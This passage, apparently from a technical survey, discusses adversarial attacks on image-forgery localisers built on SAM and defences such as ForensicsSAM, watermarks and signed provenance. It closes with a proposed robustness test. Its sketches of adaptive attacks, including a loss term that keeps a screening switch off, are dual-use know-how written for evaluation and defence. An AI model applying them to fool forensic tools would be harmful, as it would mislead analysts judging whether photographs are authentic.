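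It responds to attacks that use only a public backbone, in this case the image encoder of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a model that outlines objects. AutoSAM and FakeShield both build on SAM. The attacker looks for the perturbation, within a set budget, that moves the encoder's features as far as possible from those of the original picture. With a budget of ε = 8/255 and only eight iterations, such attacks cut AutoSAM's average F1 from 0.63 to about 0.25, and FakeShield's from 0.59 to between 0.26 and 0.28.

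ForensicsSAM also uses SAM's encoder, adding small modules that are always active and help it detect forgery traces. A separate screening network takes the image's pixels and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for how likely an attack is. A score above 0.5 switches on a second set of modules, the correction modules, which Peng and colleagues trained to bring the features of an attacked image back to those of the clean one.

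ForensicsSAM's average F1 was 0.753 on unattacked forgeries and between 0.630 and 0.660 under four kinds of attack at budgets of 8/255 and 12/255. Removing the correction modules lowered F1 under attack to about 0.25, so they account for nearly all of the protection. The screening network classified 99.8% of unattacked pictures as clean and at least 99.8% of attacked ones as attacked, though it was trained on only one of the four attacks.

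In the earlier example of a service that checks 10,000 pictures, 100 of them attacked, a screening network this accurate would raise about 120 alarms, of which 100 would be right. If only ten pictures were attacked, it would raise about 30 alarms, of which ten would be right. Either result is far more useful than the localiser's own flags. Screening may also be the defence most likely to work against planted regions, because it detects the perturbation and doesn't depend on the map the attacker wants. This is an inference, and the tests favoured screening because the attacks were strong. Peng and colleagues also give no screening accuracy for attacked pictures that were later recompressed.

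The screening results also cast doubt on a conclusion in the group's earlier paper, that the attack barely shows in the pixels. Peng and colleagues had reduced 500 pairs of original and attacked pictures to points in three dimensions. The points overlapped when computed from pixels but separated when computed from the localiser's features. However, a network can find attacks from the pixels almost perfectly, which suggests that the reduction to three dimensions lost the difference.

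ForensicsSAM also gives a real-or-forged verdict, which was right for 82% of unattacked pictures and 100% of attacked ones. Attacks shouldn't make a verdict more accurate, so this result needs explaining before anyone relies on ForensicsSAM for authentic photographs. Either all the attacked pictures were forgeries, or the network has learned to label any attacked picture as forged. In the second case, an attacker could discredit an authentic photograph just by adding attack noise.

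### Attacks designed around the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces. It is the fairest test, because a defence that relies on secrecy may fail once someone publishes or steals it. The suppression module and ForensicsSAM are both public.

Peng and colleagues describe their tests of the suppression module as white-box, but they computed the attacks on the localiser alone. The attacker knew nothing about the module in front of it. Let f be the localiser and s the module. An adaptive attacker with a target map T would minimise

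L(f(x + δ + s(x + δ)), T)

instead of L(f(x + δ), T). Both networks are differentiable, so PGD works as before and backpropagation simply continues through the module to the pixels. The module might still make the attack harder, but the published scores can't show by how much.

Peng and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on ForensicsSAM. Its screening network started from a public model, and they added noise computed to mislead that model. The trained screening network still recognised 99.9% of the pictures as attacked, and F1 stayed at 0.65 or above. The test was partial because the attacker knew the public starting model but not the trained network's weights.

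More directly, an attacker with the final weights could keep the correction modules off, since they stay off while the screening score c is below 0.5. The attacker could minimise L(map, T) + γ · max(0, c − 0.4), where γ weights the second term. That term keeps c low, and the first then moves the map towards T in a network without its corrections, the same network whose F1 fell to 0.25. The switch has no usable gradient, but the attacker doesn't need one, because the aim is to leave it off. Only an experiment could show whether a small perturbation can both keep c low and produce the target map.

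Neither defence has been tested against an attack that makes the detector flag a region of the attacker's choosing. The Carlini-Wagner attack on the suppression module aimed for a blank map, and the other five attacks raised the loss against the true mask. The attacks on SAM's encoder had no target map.

### A second localiser, or a second output

An analyst can also run another tool on the image without altering it. This works well against planted regions, which mostly failed to appear in a second, differently built localiser when Boato and colleagues tried it. It is less useful when the first map is blank, because Rozsa and colleagues found that hiding attacks could transfer among EXIF-SC, Noiseprint and SpliceRadar, even though the three were trained on different tasks.

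How much a second tool's result should change the analyst's judgement depends on how often the tools agree about real edits. Suppose the second tool confirms 60% of the real edits that the first one marks, but only 5% of planted regions. If the analyst initially considers a planted region and a real edit equally likely, a confirmation lowers the probability of a planted region from 50% to 8%, while a missing confirmation raises it only to 70%. For recent AI edits, 60% is probably too high because many localisers miss most of the edited area, and a missing confirmation would then be even weaker evidence of a planted region. If the attacker has perturbed the image to fool both tools, they will agree on the false region.

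*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) turns this kind of comparison into an automatic alarm for self-driving cars. One network draws boxes around objects in a street scene, and another outlines them. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap enough. If the first network finds ten objects, the second finds eight and six match, the matches make up 0.6 of the first network's detections and 0.75 of the second's. The harmonic mean of these shares, 0.67, is the image's consistency score, and a low score triggers the alarm.

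They attacked 11 networks with 40 iterations of PGD at ε = 16/255, a large perturbation budget, and tested 30 pairs of networks. The score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUC above 0.85 for every pair and 0.999 for the best. In the best pairs, the two networks had similar designs. The attack affected both networks but caused different mistakes in each, so their outputs disagreed. Weaker perturbations were harder to detect.

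Unlike the two forensic defences, this one was tested against an adaptive attack. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit added a term that rewards the attacker when the two networks agree. For one pair of networks, the consistency score was 0.91 on clean pictures, 0.34 when the attacker fooled both networks at once without the extra term, and 0.52 with it. The AUC fell to 0.95, which is still high.

A planted region could be harder to catch by comparing two networks' outputs. The adaptive attacker had to cause many errors in both networks and also make those errors match. Someone planting a region can give both networks the same target map, so the errors match automatically if the attack succeeds. Localisers also disagree on unattacked images far more than street-scene networks do, so an alarm based on disagreement would go off constantly.

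An analyst could instead compare the outputs of a single localiser, such as TruFor's map and integrity score. A bright region with a low integrity score is suspicious, though an attacker might be able to control both using the two-part loss described earlier.

### Earlier copies, signed records and watermarks

When detection tools are inconclusive, an analyst who has an earlier copy of the file with the original pixels can subtract one image from the other to see what changed. A perturbation usually appears as faint noise over much of the image, and a pasted object as large differences in one place.

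Often the only earlier copy is a compressed one from a website, and compression can change the pixels more than an attack does. The analyst then has to compare visible content, which is often enough. If the person marked as pasted in already appears in the earlier copy, nobody added them afterwards. The image could still have been edited before that copy was made. The analyst also needs an independent reason to believe that the copy is older.

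Signed provenance records are meant to show whether an image has changed since a camera or editing program signed it. The camera or program computes a hash, a short code that changes if any part of the image data changes, and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone can then check the image against the signed hash, and the check fails if an attacker has since perturbed the picture.

The check also fails after harmless recompression, and many websites remove the record entirely, so a missing or broken record is weak evidence of an attack. A valid record shows only that the file hasn't changed since it was signed. An attacker who perturbs a photograph and then exports it from a program that signs its output gets a valid record for the perturbed file. The record may list the steps performed in that program, but it can't show what happened before, or whether the scene was staged.

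*VeriOrigin* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a protective watermark, made of two faint signals, to a picture's pixels before the owner publishes it. One signal identifies the source and should survive compression. Later edits disturb the other, and a detector network uses the disturbance to locate the edits.

The owner can also recover the original exactly if the file has not gone through lossy processing. The method divides the pixels into the black and white squares of a checkerboard. One network reads the black squares and computes small changes to the white ones. Another reads the altered white squares and computes changes to the black ones. The white squares don't change after that, so the owner can use them to compute the second set of changes again and subtract it from the black squares. The restored black squares are what the first network read, so the owner can then compute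 the first set of changes and subtract it from the white squares. A perturbation would break this recovery and so reveal that the file had changed, but a single JPEG compression would do the same.

The watermark cannot reveal edits made before someone embedded it, and most pictures have no watermark. Its detector is also a neural network that outputs a map, so an attacker who has the weights might be able to make it flag a chosen region too. However, the attacker would be working against a signal the defender chose rather than traces a camera left by accident.

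A missing watermark doesn't prove an attack either. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Away the Evidence*, argue that routine AI editing can erase a watermark by accident. Diffusion-based editors add noise to a picture and then remove it, and they tend to remove the faint watermark along with the noise. The argument is theoretical, and the paper's result tables are hypothetical.

### A test for planted regions

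A developer who wants to claim that a localiser resists planted regions could run the following test.

1. Use at least 300 authentic photographs from several collections. The collections used to test *ForensicsSAM* contain 3,554. Add forged pictures for attacks that hide one area and plant another. If no attack succeeds on 300 pictures, the true success rate could still be about 1%.
2. Give each picture several target maps: compact shapes covering 0.5%, 2% and 10% of the pixels, the outline of a person or object, and something difficult such as a ring. Choose the positions at random.
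3. State the budget. Test at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, with at least 300 iterations and several random starts, and report PSNR. Save each attacked picture as an ordinary image file before scoring it, because rounding to whole brightness levels can weaken the attack.
4. Attack the complete system, including any cleaning module, screening network and switch. If the analyst will recompress pictures, optimise through the recompression. Repeat the test with an attacker who has only the public backbone, and with one who has only a different localiser.
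5. Score the false region and the real edit separately, at a threshold fixed in advance.

The developer should score the false region by the share of its pixels that the localiser marks and the share of all marked pixels that fall inside it. The attack could count as successful if both are above one half. Zhu and colleagues counted a mark anywhere on an authentic picture as a success, which is too lenient for this purpose. The developer needs the same scores for unattacked pictures, because some localisers mark authentic photographs anyway. SAFIRE's accuracy in the ForensicsSAM tests implies that it classified almost every authentic picture as forged.

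Evaluations should score recovery of the real edit by recall and F1 against the true mask, and score the false region separately. If a defence recovers all of a hidden 2,000-pixel edit but leaves a false region of the same size fully marked, F1 against the true mask is 0.67, which looks like a good recovery even though the detector still flags the region the attacker chose.
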